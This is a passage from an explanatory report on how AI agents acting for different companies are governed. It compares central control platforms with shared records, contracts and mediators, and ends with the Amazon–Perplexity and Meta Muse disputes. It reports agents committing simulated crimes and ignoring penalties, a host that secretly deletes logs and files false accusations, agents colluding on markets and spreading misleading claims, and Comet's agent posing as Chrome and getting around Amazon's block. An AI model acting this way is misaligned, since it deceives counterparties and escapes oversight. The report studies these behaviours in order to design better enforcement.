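|---|---|---|---|
| Agents it can restrict | Those built on its models | Those it recognises on its platform | Those its customers connect |
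| What it sees best | The model's workings | Offers, messages and sales | Permissions and actions |
| What it usually cannot do | See how a customer has set up the agent | Retrain the model | Restrict the counterparty's agent |

### Accountable to whom?

The owner listed on an AI Passport answers to the enterprise that issued it, and so does ServiceNow, as that enterprise's supplier. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the shopper has only the rights that the law and the shop's terms provide. Naming an owner gives the shopper no additional claim against anyone, but it makes the right person easier to find, which matters a good deal.

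ServiceNow says that Control Tower gives enterprises control over every agent "regardless of where it runs". This covers agents from many suppliers on many clouds, but they all work for the enterprise that uses Control Tower. The third-party agent in the refund demonstration, for example, was made by another company but still worked for that enterprise. When agents from two companies trade with each other, a buyer that has installed Control Tower still can't suspend the seller's agent.

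AI Passport could help the two sides deal with each other, because ServiceNow has used open specifications that let other companies' products issue and verify credentials. In the purchase above the limit, a credential with the corrected limit would have let the seller's system reject the order. But several companies would then be issuing credentials, and each seller would have to decide whose to accept, so no single company would be in control.

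Accountability can also blur between a platform and its customer, so the company that designed the controls may not be the one held responsible when they fail. HubSpot, a maker of sales and marketing software, lets businesses build agents by filling in templates. Staufer and colleagues call the resulting agent a joint product because HubSpot cannot foresee every use and the business cannot inspect the underlying model. The business becomes responsible for guardrails specific to its agent. Enterprise agent platforms also generally leave customers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system.

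### The costs of acting alone and acting fast

A company that can stop an agent immediately may stop the wrong one. Pitre herself says that shutting down an agent is easy, but that knowing why to do it takes knowledge of the business. To address this, ServiceNow maps each agent to the business processes that depend on it and starts with mild measures. An administrator can restore a paused agent and record the reason. This design seems sensible, but a customer's map of its own processes may not include a supplier waiting for the agent to confirm an order.

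Not all agents had such fine controls at the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four agents that ran autonomously had no documented stop option, and on some enterprise platforms the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment.

Central control also creates a single point of failure. If thousands of companies rely on one vendor's credentials, an attacker who learns to issue valid ones can get past the checks at all of them. Security vendors need safeguards too. ServiceNow's own agents were among eight products in the index with known security incidents or reported concerns, though that doesn't show that Control Tower is insecure. Depending on a few model developers brings similar risks, in addition to the errors that identical models share. An outage, price rise or safety regression at one developer would affect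 many agents at once.

The same speed lets a company change rules without the consent of the people they affect. Few users would want to be consulted before a platform blocks a new prompt injection. But changing who pays for mistaken orders is not an emergency, and the sellers who will bear the cost have good reason to want a say. The need to act quickly in an attack justifies a power to suspend agents briefly, but not leaving every other rule to the same company.

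In its comparison with the web, NVIDIA rightly says that security improved when browsers stopped trusting the code on web pages. This did not require a single company to govern the web. Several companies made browsers, users could switch between them, and NVIDIA itself credits "the community" with building encrypted connections.

### Commercial conflicts of interest

A vendor that governs other companies' agents usually has business with those companies. ServiceNow sells its own agents, and in October 2026 OpenAI announced that more of its models and agents would go into ServiceNow's products. If one of those agents misbehaves, ServiceNow has to advise its customer on whether to cut off a partner's product. ServiceNow also integrates with Anthropic and Microsoft, which should weaken any temptation to favour OpenAI, but its customers can't easily check whether its advice is impartial.

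NVIDIA's position is even stronger because many rival developers depend on its chips. Futurum Group's *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane* notes that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run unmodified inside OpenShell. The analysts argue that if enterprises adopt OpenShell as their standard, NVIDIA will control the governance boundary for agents that run on competitors' models.

This may overstate the danger. OpenShell is open source and others can extend it to Arm and Intel processors, so a customer who distrusts NVIDIA's version has an alternative. Leaving Sentry is harder because it runs on NVIDIA's own BlueField-4 hardware. A host platform that sells its own goods or agents has a stronger conflict of interest, because its safety rules can also keep out rivals.

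Even companies that sell central control work in coalitions with one firm at the center. Anthony notes that no single provider sees every layer an agent touches, from the user's device to the network. ServiceNow is working with the identity company Okta on agent credentials. Kong, which makes software for connecting AI systems, announced in October that it was a founding member of ServiceNow's Control Tower Alliance (Kong, 2026). More than 100 organisations, including Anthropic, Microsoft and ServiceNow, are working with NVIDIA's platform.

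### Would customers notice bad service?

The reputation argument assumes that customers can tell when a company has served them badly. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) provides a small test of this. In December 2025, Anthropic set up a marketplace in its San Francisco office where agents bought and sold employees' belongings. Claude interviewed 69 volunteers about what they wanted to trade, and each had $100 to spend. The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals without human approval. Anthropic had made the models, hosted the market and written the rules, so it had the powers of both a developer and a host.

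The agents played out the market four times in parallel, but people exchanged goods based on only one of those runs. In that run, every agent used Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the others, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Those deals were never carried out, so no one lost money by having the weaker agent.

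People with Haiku got measurably worse results than people with Opus, who completed about two more deals. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

Participants then reviewed their results from all four versions without knowing which model had represented them. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

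With so few people, the ranking can't rule out that some noticed a difference. A person might also reasonably prefer the version in which they overpaid by $2 for something they really wanted. Still, these participants could compare four sets of results, while an ordinary customer sees only one. The participants also couldn't easily have corrected the problem, because telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices set by sellers who gave that instruction.

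Project Deal supports one part of the case for private control and weakens another. Anthropic used its inside information well when it detected the disadvantage of using the weaker model from its own records and chose to publish it. But customer complaints would not have forced it to do either, and 46% of the people it surveyed said they would pay for a similar service. A company that sells both models would also have little reason to fix the gap, since the gap gives customers a reason to buy the better one.

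The experiment measured prices, not safety. Customers would surely notice an agent that emptied their bank accounts, and the company responsible would suffer for it. A company's concern for its reputation is likely to prevent such conspicuous disasters much better than it prevents small losses spread over many people, or harm to counterparties who aren't its customers.

### What agent makers publish about safety

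Customers who can't judge an agent's safety from experience need test results, but at the end of 2025 they had few. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of 30 agents, such as guardrails, sandboxing and evaluations, and found nothing public in 135 of the 240 cases. The makers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no information about third-party testing. Only four had a system card (a document on risks and test results) written for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

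A company may test an agent thoroughly and publish nothing, so these figures measure only disclosure. The index also excludes tests of the model alone, which is reasonable because an agent's tools, memory and planning can create dangers that those tests would miss. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, and only four of the 30 provided substantive comments.

The pattern gives the reputation argument some support. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, which all have well-known brands to protect, reported the most, and Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories. Enterprise agents had the largest gaps, with 66% of their safety entries empty, compared with 44% for chat agents. Their makers tended to offer data security certificates instead. Large customers may get more details privately under contract, but that doesn't help the shopper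 or supplier on the other side of a deal.

The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), had already found that developers shared plenty about what their agents could do but little about safety. The second edition covers fewer products under different criteria, so comparing the two can't show whether disclosure is improving. But they suggest that a year of rapidly growing public interest was not enough to make safety reporting normal. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that policymakers may need to make reporting mandatory.

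### When one company should be in charge

Single-company control is the better choice when one organisation owns all the agents and bears most of the consequences of their mistakes. Hyland-Wood and colleagues, who generally favour shared enforcement, accept that guardrails run by the operator suit such a system. These systems can be very large. Users at the US Department of War have created more than 100,000 agents on its GenAI.mil service, according to *Why the DOW’s 100,000 agents need an AI Control Tower*, a Defense One report page sponsored by ServiceNow. Giving other organisations a vote on the agents there that sort internal paperwork would add delay without protecting anyone.

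The environment should also have clear limits. HubSpot's agents mostly work on a company's own databases and internal tools, which Staufer and colleagues describe as a natural sandbox. Once those agents can email strangers or sign orders, people who never chose HubSpot depend on its controls.

Being able to undo the agent's actions helps a great deal. An administrator can correct a wrong label on a document in a minute. A wrong change to the document's permissions is more serious, because an outsider may read the file before anyone changes it back. NVIDIA reports that robotics and energy organisations are working with its platform. Stopping a robot within milliseconds can prevent its next movement but can't undo what it has already done.

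One host can also be a good choice for agents with different owners if the stakes are low, the owners can easily leave and the host has no interest in who wins. The last condition matters a great deal. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulation, a central host prevented every crime when it was honest but not when it cheated.

Even when a mistake is easy to reverse, somebody has to be able to spot it. Most purchases in Project Deal would have been easy to reverse, since the buyers and sellers worked for the same company. But a buyer who doesn't know she overpaid has no reason to ask for her money back.

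## Preventing, punishing and mediating: tests of enforcement between agents

There are three main ways to enforce a rule on someone else's agent. Prevention means refusing a forbidden action before it takes effect, as when a payment system declines a purchase above the cardholder's cap. Deterrence means penalising the action afterwards, in the hope that the prospect of a penalty discourages it. Mediation means both sides hand a deal to a third party, which carries out both halves or neither.

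Prevention needs rules that software can apply on the spot and that always produce an answer. Computer scientists call such rules decidable. "No order above $10,000" is decidable because a program only has to compare two numbers, but "no misleading offers" is not, at least not in any form that a program could apply reliably. In *CoordX Types*, Hyland-Wood, Ewin and Robinson (2026) describe a language for writing decidable rules for a shared record. It has no open-ended loops, so every check finishes, and everyone who applies the same rule to the same entries gets the same answer.

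These guarantees are limited because a check can take into account only the entries that come before an action in its own branch of the record, plus any that the action cites. In the case of the purchase above the limit, suppose the buyer's company had posted the corrected limit of $10,000 to a shared record while its agent was still working from the old entry. The agent's order would not have cited the correction, so the software would have checked it against the old limit of $20,000 and accepted it. Everyone could have seen the conflict, but only after the sale. The parties could close this gap by requiring every large order to cite a fresh approval. The rules also have no access to the time, so a cooling-off period needs a named party to sign a statement that it has ended.

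Deterrence needs someone to report the offence, proof of who committed it and a penalty large enough to matter. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for deterring sellers from colluding: p × S ≥ Δπ, where p is the chance that an offence leads to a penalty, S is the size of the penalty and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If a seller gains $100 by colluding and has a one in four chance of being penalised, the penalty has to be at least $400.

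Mediation stops either side from taking the goods without keeping its part of the deal, so it doesn't depend on catching cheaters. But it needs an honest mediator that both sides are willing to use.

### Four crimes in a simulated town

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin compared prevention with deterrence in a simulated town of ten agents. They ran the simulation 79 times across four studies and registered their hypotheses before each study. Their town is a smaller copy of one in *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026). That paper compared five towns that started out identical except for the models inside the agents. Some towns governed themselves peacefully, while others collapsed. The town running on xAI's Grok was very violent and lost all ten agents within four days. Hyland-Wood and colleagues therefore used a Grok model throughout, as a hard case. The original software wasn't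 public, so they rebuilt the town from its published prompts and logs.

Each agent took one turn per game hour and had 39 tools for actions such as moving, talking, voting and working. It had to earn credits to buy energy, and it died after ten game hours without energy. Four of the tools let it commit crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing credits and burning buildings.

Study 1 tested prevention. In some runs, every action became a signed entry in a record and software blocked the four crime tools. These runs had no crimes, and the software blocked 87 attempts. In other runs, the agents signed every action but no rule applied, and crime stayed at roughly the level of the towns with no record, so a signed record does little until someone uses it. A third group of runs allowed each type of crime up to a fixed limit, which the agents never exceeded. In one of these, the agents reached the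 limit for intimidation and switched to punching, so a ban has to cover substitutes too. One of the three crime-free towns still collapsed because its agents ran out of energy, so preventing crime didn't guarantee that a town would thrive.

Study 2 raised the rewards for crime and added penalties. Victims and witnesses could report a crime at the police station. In one version, correct reports succeeded at the rates at which police in New South Wales take legal action, such as 30% for a punch and 6.5% for arson. In the other, the signed record proved every correct report. Over five runs each, these towns had 267 and 260 crimes, more than the 191 in towns with no enforcement. Towns that refused crimes again had none. But this was a poor test of deterrence, because few victims went to the station. They reported 16% of crimes in the first version and only 4% in the second.

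In Study 3, agents could report crimes from anywhere, and they then reported about a third of them. The signed record proved 36 of 39 reports (92%), and the other three matched no crime. Without the record, 21 of 50 reports (42%) succeeded. There were 118 crimes with the record and 154 without it, and crime was lower with the record in four of the five matched pairs of runs.

The 42% is weak evidence of how good witnesses are, because the researchers set the odds in advance from the police figures. The gap in proof was therefore largely an input to the study. The drop in crime is more informative, but the wording of the agents' instructions may alone have caused it. One group read that a reported crime "is always proven", while the other read only that it might be.

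### When penalties work

The penalties had little effect on the agents that received them. The median time from a penalty to the same agent's next crime was one game hour, or one turn.

However, one agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 penalties in Study 3 and committed 86% of the crimes. Its profile, which came from the original town, included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. So the result mostly shows that penalties don't deter an agent whose owner has told it to make trouble. This matters because a counterparty can't see those instructions, but it is weak evidence about agents in general. The other nine agents committed 28 crimes without the record and 11 with it, which hints that more certain proof deterred some of them.

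The penalties were also too small. An agent gained 80 points of Influence, which raised its pay, for each intimidation and lost 210 if a report against it was proven. With a third of crimes reported and every correct report proven, Hyland-Wood and colleagues put the expected penalty at about 69 points, so even an agent that calculated perfectly would have kept offending. By the same arithmetic, the penalty would have had to be about 240 points with the record and about 500 without it to cancel the gain.

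Fines worked much better in the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. Pairs of agents sold two products, with instructions to maximise profit. Left alone, the agents often divided the market, each taking one product. The researchers then added a program that looked for this pattern in public sales data. It issued a warning, then rising fines, then a suspension, and it gave offenders a way to regain good standing. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%, with 90 runs in each condition. A ban in the agents' instructions made no reliable difference.

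Two differences from the town probably explain much of this. The fines reduced the profit that the agents had been told to pursue, whereas Anchor had been told to prioritize conflict. The program could also find the evidence itself, so nobody had to file a complaint.

Letting agents punish one another looks less promising. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports on a game in which players pay into a common pot that benefits everyone. When players could fine one another, contributions fell slightly. At several model sizes, agents that had contributed more received more punishment. The models that showed this pattern were small, with up to 14 billion parameters, so stronger ones may punish more sensibly.

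Some penalties work even on an agent that ignores fines. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists examples such as taking away the agent's tools, closing its communication channels and excluding it from the network. These penalties punish an agent by preventing it from offending again. The town's penalties left Anchor free to act on its next turn, and a suspension would probably have prevented much of the crime.

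### A host that cheats

In the first three studies, one honest program checked every action and judged every report. Any competent central host could have done the same, which is the assumption behind the case for control by a single company. Study 4 dropped this assumption and divided the ten agents among three organisations. Organisation C had Anchor and three others, while A and B had three each. The study had 20 runs, five in each of four conditions.

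In half of the runs, C was the central host. It ran the software that blocked crimes, kept the only log and judged all reports. In the other half, each organisation ran its own checks on a shared record. An action took effect only if every organisation except the actor's accepted it, and a report succeeded only if organisations other than the accused's confirmed the crime.

C was honest in half of the runs of each kind. In the rest, it followed a script:

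1. It skipped the check on its own agents, so that their crimes would go through.
2. It deleted those crimes from the log it held.
3. Every four game hours, one of its agents falsely accused a random agent of A or B of intimidation.

| | Crimes that took effect | Attempts refused | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central host, honest | 0 | 69 | none filed by script |
| Central host, cheating | 71 | 6 | 55 of 55 |
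| Shared record, C honest | 0 | 88 | none filed by script |
| Shared record, C cheating | 0 | 129 | 0 of 55 |

Agents also filed 42 complaints under the cheating host, which upheld none. Anchor committed all 71 crimes, 39 of them against agents of its own organisation, C. Those agents filed 15 of the complaints, so C's cheating harmed its own agents too. With the shared record, C's software approved 79 criminal actions by C's agents, but the software of A and B refused them all.

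These results followed from the rules. If a host lets its own agents do anything and nobody else can check, their crimes will succeed. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge this and list the outcomes as checks on the set-up instead of hypotheses. Study 4 therefore shows that the software worked as intended. It can't show how often real hosts cheat, or whether the record would survive cleverer cheating, because nobody in the study attacked the protocol itself.

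The shared record still relied on an honest program to count the approvals and carry out the actions. In a real market, a bank or a warehouse might do this. A bank could ignore the record and pay out anyway, though the signed entries would help show that it had done so.

The three researchers were testing their own work, since they designed the system of rules that runs on the protocol. They published their code, data and every run, which guards well against selective reporting but not against a choice of comparison that favours the protocol. The study has no central host that gives every party signed receipts or lets an outsider audit its log. Such a host might have stopped some of the same cheats with less overhead.

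The researchers expected the agents of A and B to stop filing useless reports or to strike back at C. Instead, their complaints rose from three on the first day to 24 on the second, and no agent proposed removing any of C's agents from the town. The researchers conclude that agents can't currently be relied on to notice a dishonest host. They may be right, but the agents may also have believed their instructions, which said in every condition that crimes were refused and that reported crimes were proven. This was false under the cheating host.

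### Two colluders, or one refuser

Only one organisation cheated in Study 4, but its rules also determine what would happen in worse cases.

If B and C collude against A, they still can't commit the forbidden acts, because anything their agents do needs A's acceptance. One honest organisation is enough to stop a forbidden action, however many of the others collude.

Convictions are less reliable. When one of A's agents is accused, only B and C can confirm or deny the offence, so they could confirm one that never happened. A program that took their word for it would punish an innocent agent. A court that asked to see the signed entry would find none, because B and C could not forge the agent's signature. B could also shield C by denying a real offence, although A would keep its own signed copy as evidence.

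A also cannot control its own agents' actions once those actions reach the record. If one of its agents malfunctioned and tried something forbidden, B and C could allow the action and then report it. A therefore still needs guardrails around its own agents.

If C refuses everything, all of A's and B's agents halt, because each of their actions needs C's acceptance. C's agents can carry on as long as A and B keep applying the rules honestly. In the town, A's and B's agents would be unable to work or buy energy and would die when their credits ran out. C could therefore kill them all without committing a crime, and a server crash at C could have the same effect.

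A and B could prove that C was refusing valid actions, because anyone can rerun the checks. But to let their agents resume work, they would also need an agreement on when they may overrule or expel C.

They could also require fewer approvals. Suppose there are n organisations and an action needs k approvals from the n − 1 that didn't propose it. A forbidden action then gets through if k of them are accomplices, and a permitted action fails if n − k of them refuse. The two numbers always add up to n, so lowering k makes vetoes harder but collusion easier by the same amount. With three organisations and two approvals, as in Study 4, collusion takes two accomplices and a veto takes one refuser. Requiring only one approval swaps those numbers. Ten organisations that required six approvals would be fairly safe from both, since collusion would take six accomplices and a veto four refusers. So a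 shared record suits a large group of independent organisations much better than a group of three.

### Contracts and mediators

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested other ways to get self-interested agents to cooperate. Six models, each told to maximise its own points, made more than 50,000 decisions in the prisoner's dilemma and three other games that set private gain against the common good. In the table, 0 is the result if everyone betrays and 1 if everyone cooperates.

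| Mechanism | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Reputation: new partners each round, with their history visible | 0.23 to 0.32 |
| Repetition: the same partner many times | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.80 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two betrayers get 1 each. If only one betrays, it gets 3 and its victim gets nothing. A contract could require a lone betrayer to pay its victim 2 points, so that betraying a cooperator earns 1 point instead of 3 and cooperating becomes the better choice. A mediator could play for anyone who delegates to it, cooperating if both players delegate and betraying if only one does. If one player delegates, the other then gets 2 points by also delegating and at most 1 by staying out.

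Most of mediation's shortfall came from two of the weaker models, which often failed to delegate. When the researchers simulated users switching to whichever models scored best, mediation, contracts and repetition all rose to about 0.99 or higher. The result for repetition is especially useful because repetition needs no outside enforcer. Companies that deal with each other every week may need much less outside enforcement than strangers do.

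Tewolde and colleagues assumed perfect enforcement. Contract payments happened automatically, and the mediator always followed its published plan. Their results show that capable agents will use an honest enforcer, but not how to find one.

Mediation also performed best in a larger market. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026), 18 agents bartered three goods over 200 rounds. Each agent could make only one good and benefited only from the other two, so it had to trade. It could also cheat by taking a partner's goods and delivering nothing. After round 50, the researchers began adding agents that always cheated, until there were 16 of these attackers. The scores below are the average benefit to an honest agent over the whole run.

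| Mechanism | Total benefit |
|---|---|
| Mediator that carries out both sides of a trade | 1,556 |
| Freedom to drop and choose trading partners | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator with fines and suspensions | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Court that hears complaints for a fee | 852 |
| Paying to punish other agents | 685 |

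Ng and Shen conclude that preventing betrayal works better than punishing it. Their results support this ranking, but their explanation for the worst results is incomplete. The court and paid punishment both did badly even before any attackers arrived. In the first 50 rounds, honest agents earned 206 with the court and 189 with paid punishment, compared with 318 with communication only. Ng and Shen blame free riding, in which agents leave others to pay for punishment. But if nobody paid to punish, the market should have done about as well as with communication only, and with paid punishment it did about 40% worse. The fees and penalties may have caused much of the loss.

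The automatic regulator, which Ng and Shen adapted from Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, also punished offenders but did slightly better than communication alone. This suggests that punishment works least well when victims or volunteers must carry it out at a loss to themselves. Each mechanism was run only once, so small gaps in the ranking are weak evidence of real differences.

Contracts ranked first in *CoopEval* but did worse than no mechanism in the market. One likely reason is that the market's agents had to propose, review and sign a contract for each trade. They completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 with communication only. They also breached 21% of the contracts that came due. In *CoopEval*, the players agreed on one contract and then played one game. Contracts may therefore suit an occasional large deal, such as the server purchase, better than a stream of small ones.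 The market's mediator was free and took one step to use, but a commercial mediator might charge a fee or take more steps.

### A middleman that both sides can check

If mediation works well but a dishonest host is dangerous, the parties would benefit from a mediator whose honesty they can verify. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes one called the Airlock, a sealed environment in which the agent runs and through which all of its actions must pass. The software is open, and both sides can check that the machine is running the correct version before they sign a contract. For every action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. Finding a proof can be hard, but the untrusted agent does that work, and the Airlock only has to check the result,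 which is easy.

In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent. The contract allows €2,000 for the trip, requires hotels rated at least 7 out of 10 and lets the agent share the passport only with the consulate. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but it can't prove that the hotel qualifies. It requests a rating, which is 5, so the booking stays blocked. The Airlock holds the agency's €300 fee until the agent proves that the trip is booked and the visa granted, after which the family can't withhold it.

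This would deal with the cheating host of Study 4, because the parties would see before signing that the host was running altered software. They would still have to trust the tools' descriptions. If a booking service charges more than its description allows, a valid proof won't keep the family within its budget. The design covers only one agent under one contract so far, and the travel example illustrates the design without testing it.

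Another limit is that no formula can determine whether a hotel is pleasant. The parties therefore appoint an expert in advance, such as a particular model with a fixed prompt, and its rating counts as true under the contract even if the family arrives and disagrees.

### Which acts to forbid, and who was misled

All of these mechanisms enforce rules that someone else has to choose. In the town, the researchers decided that four tools were crimes and took the crime budgets from Australian victim statistics. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement can't repair an agreement with the wrong terms. Enforcement can even make a bad agreement more effective. For example, sellers could write a minimum price into a contract and have software enforce it perfectly. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their findings could also help agents collude.

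These mechanisms also cannot detect whether a permitted message is misleading. Ng and Shen tried six sets of instructions for attackers in the market with the mediator. In the most damaging version, the attackers mentioned a real trade that anyone could look up, then added an uncheckable claim, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. They also flooded honest agents with tempting offers they never meant to honour. In rounds 51 to 100, trades between honest agents fell by 28.5%, from 1,912 to 1,367. Over the whole run, honest agents earned 13.3% less than they had against simple cheats.

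The exact size of the harm is uncertain. Each version of the attack was run only once, so chance could account for differences as large as the 14% by which one of the weaker versions seemed to raise earnings. But the mechanism is plausible, because although the mediator made every trade it handled safe, the attackers could still persuade honest agents not to trade with each other.

People have to settle disputes like this. Reid and colleagues suggest that contracts or platform terms define acceptable conduct for agents, name arbitrators, say what counts as evidence and allow time to cancel large commitments. They note that this works only at human speed. An arbitrator with a signed record could quickly confirm who sent a message and that the trade it mentioned took place, but would need longer to decide whether the claim about the partner's motives was false and whether it lost anyone a deal.

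## When a guardrail shuts out competitors

A host platform that can block a dangerous agent can also block a competitor's agent, and the two decisions may look the same from outside. Suppose a marketplace blocks a shopping agent and cites security. The agent may leak customers' passwords, and it may also draw shoppers away from the marketplace's own agent and advertisements. The marketplace holds most of the evidence that would show which concern led to the block, such as fraud records and internal emails.

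Even a sensible safety rule can be used to shut out competitors. If agents have to identify themselves, a platform can trace a bad order to the company behind the agent, but it can also block every agent that a rival makes. A company that expects to be blocked has a reason to hide its agent's identity, and doing so gives the platform a better reason to treat the agent as a threat.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

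Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's own computer and includes an agent, the Assistant. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), when a user asks for an item on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions, which the Assistant carries out in the user's browser.

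*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), written by Amazon's lawyer, gives the company's version of how the dispute began. In November 2024, Perplexity agreed to stop placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts of its own. In August 2025, Amazon noticed Comet's agent in its store, presenting itself as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent. Perplexity refused, Amazon blocked the agent, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block.

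Some of Amazon's complaints concerned security. According to Kaba, Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords and payment details, and outside researchers had found that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection and phishing. Others concerned the quality of the shopping. For instance, Comet might not choose the best price, and it didn't offer to add an item to a delivery the customer already had coming.

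The complaint about hijacked agents is stronger than the one about missed delivery options. A hijacked agent can cost Amazon and its sellers money, so they have a legitimate interest in keeping it out. A missed delivery option mostly hurts the shopper who chose to use Comet, and that shopper can go back to using Amazon directly.

Perplexity replied that an agent working for a user isn't an outsider and "has exactly the same permissions you have", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site*. It later told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads, Atkins (2026) reported in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*. According to FindLaw, Amazon disputed this and said it was worried about a worse shopping experience.

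Amazon sued in federal court in San Francisco on 4 November 2025. It relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an anti-hacking law that forbids accessing a computer without authorisation, and on a similar California law.

In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept Comet's agent off Amazon while the case went on. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*. On this view, an agent needs the store's permission as well as the shopper's. Chesney thought the question was close, though. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, put it on hold during the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges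 Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit threw the injunction out. Its reasoning had two main steps:

1. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. Only the browser on the user's computer does.
2. The Assistant can't be the one that "accesses" Amazon either, because the law applies to people and the Assistant is a tool. The person accessing Amazon is the user.

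The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of a criminal law could turn ordinary shoppers into offenders. They found that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 10 September, the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban.

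Amazon then changed its approach, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon says that Perplexity's servers contradicted what the company had told the judges. This could matter a lot, because the August ruling depended on how the servers and the browser worked. The case is back before the trial court. In May, before the appeal was decided, Chesney set the trial for 27 September 2027 (Miller, 2026, *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date*).

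### Can a user pass on permission?

Perplexity's claim that Comet has exactly its user's permissions is stronger as a defence against hacking charges than as an argument for a right to shop on Amazon. A person who lets an assistant use her account hasn't broken into anything. But she can pass on only the permissions she has, and she has agreed to Amazon's Conditions of Use, which require agents to identify themselves. An assistant with exactly her permissions is therefore subject to the same restrictions.

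The Ninth Circuit left room for this argument. The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), quotes a footnote in which the judges wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through its user terms. They also left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. So Amazon lost its claim that Perplexity was probably breaking the anti-hacking laws, but it can still set rules for its customers and block agents by technical means.

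Goldman thinks website operators need the power to keep attackers out but will claim more of it than they need. If every site can set its own conditions for agents, people may also break contracts by accident because they didn't check the terms of each site their agent visited. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the ruling because large companies too often use the CFAA to bully newcomers.

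Under the ruling, an agent's legal protection may also depend on a design choice that has little to do with safety. Wilson Sonsini advises companies that run agents to avoid direct connections between their systems and the sites their agents use. Comet had no such connection. ChatGPT Agent works on OpenAI's virtual computer, so a court might decide that OpenAI itself is accessing the shop. ChatGPT Agent might therefore get less protection than Comet, even though it is the more open agent. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* notes that ChatGPT Agent signs its requests.

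### Amazon blocks Meta's agent

On 20 September 2026, Amazon began blocking another AI agent, Meta's Muse, this time without needing a court. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the places where Muse could shop. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that unauthorised agents violated the terms those customers had accepted.

According to Constantin, Amazon objected that Meta had never told it Muse would enter the store, that Muse didn't identify itself, and that Muse seemed to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that users' passwords went into secure storage and that the agent could use them without seeing them. An independent test of Muse could probably settle the disagreement about passwords, but a shopper who sees a pop-up can't tell who is right.

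Amazon compares shopping agents with food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison partly supports Amazon, because a restaurant can have good reasons to refuse, such as complaints about cold food that it didn't deliver. But Comet acts inside the customer's own Amazon account, so it's also a bit like a friend who collects the customer's order, and restaurants don't usually check who that friend is.

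Amazon also competes with the agents it blocks. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* describes Rufus, its shopping chatbot, and Buy for Me, an experimental agent in Amazon's app that buys from other retailers. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes the block as part of a wider fight over who will control the customer relationship.

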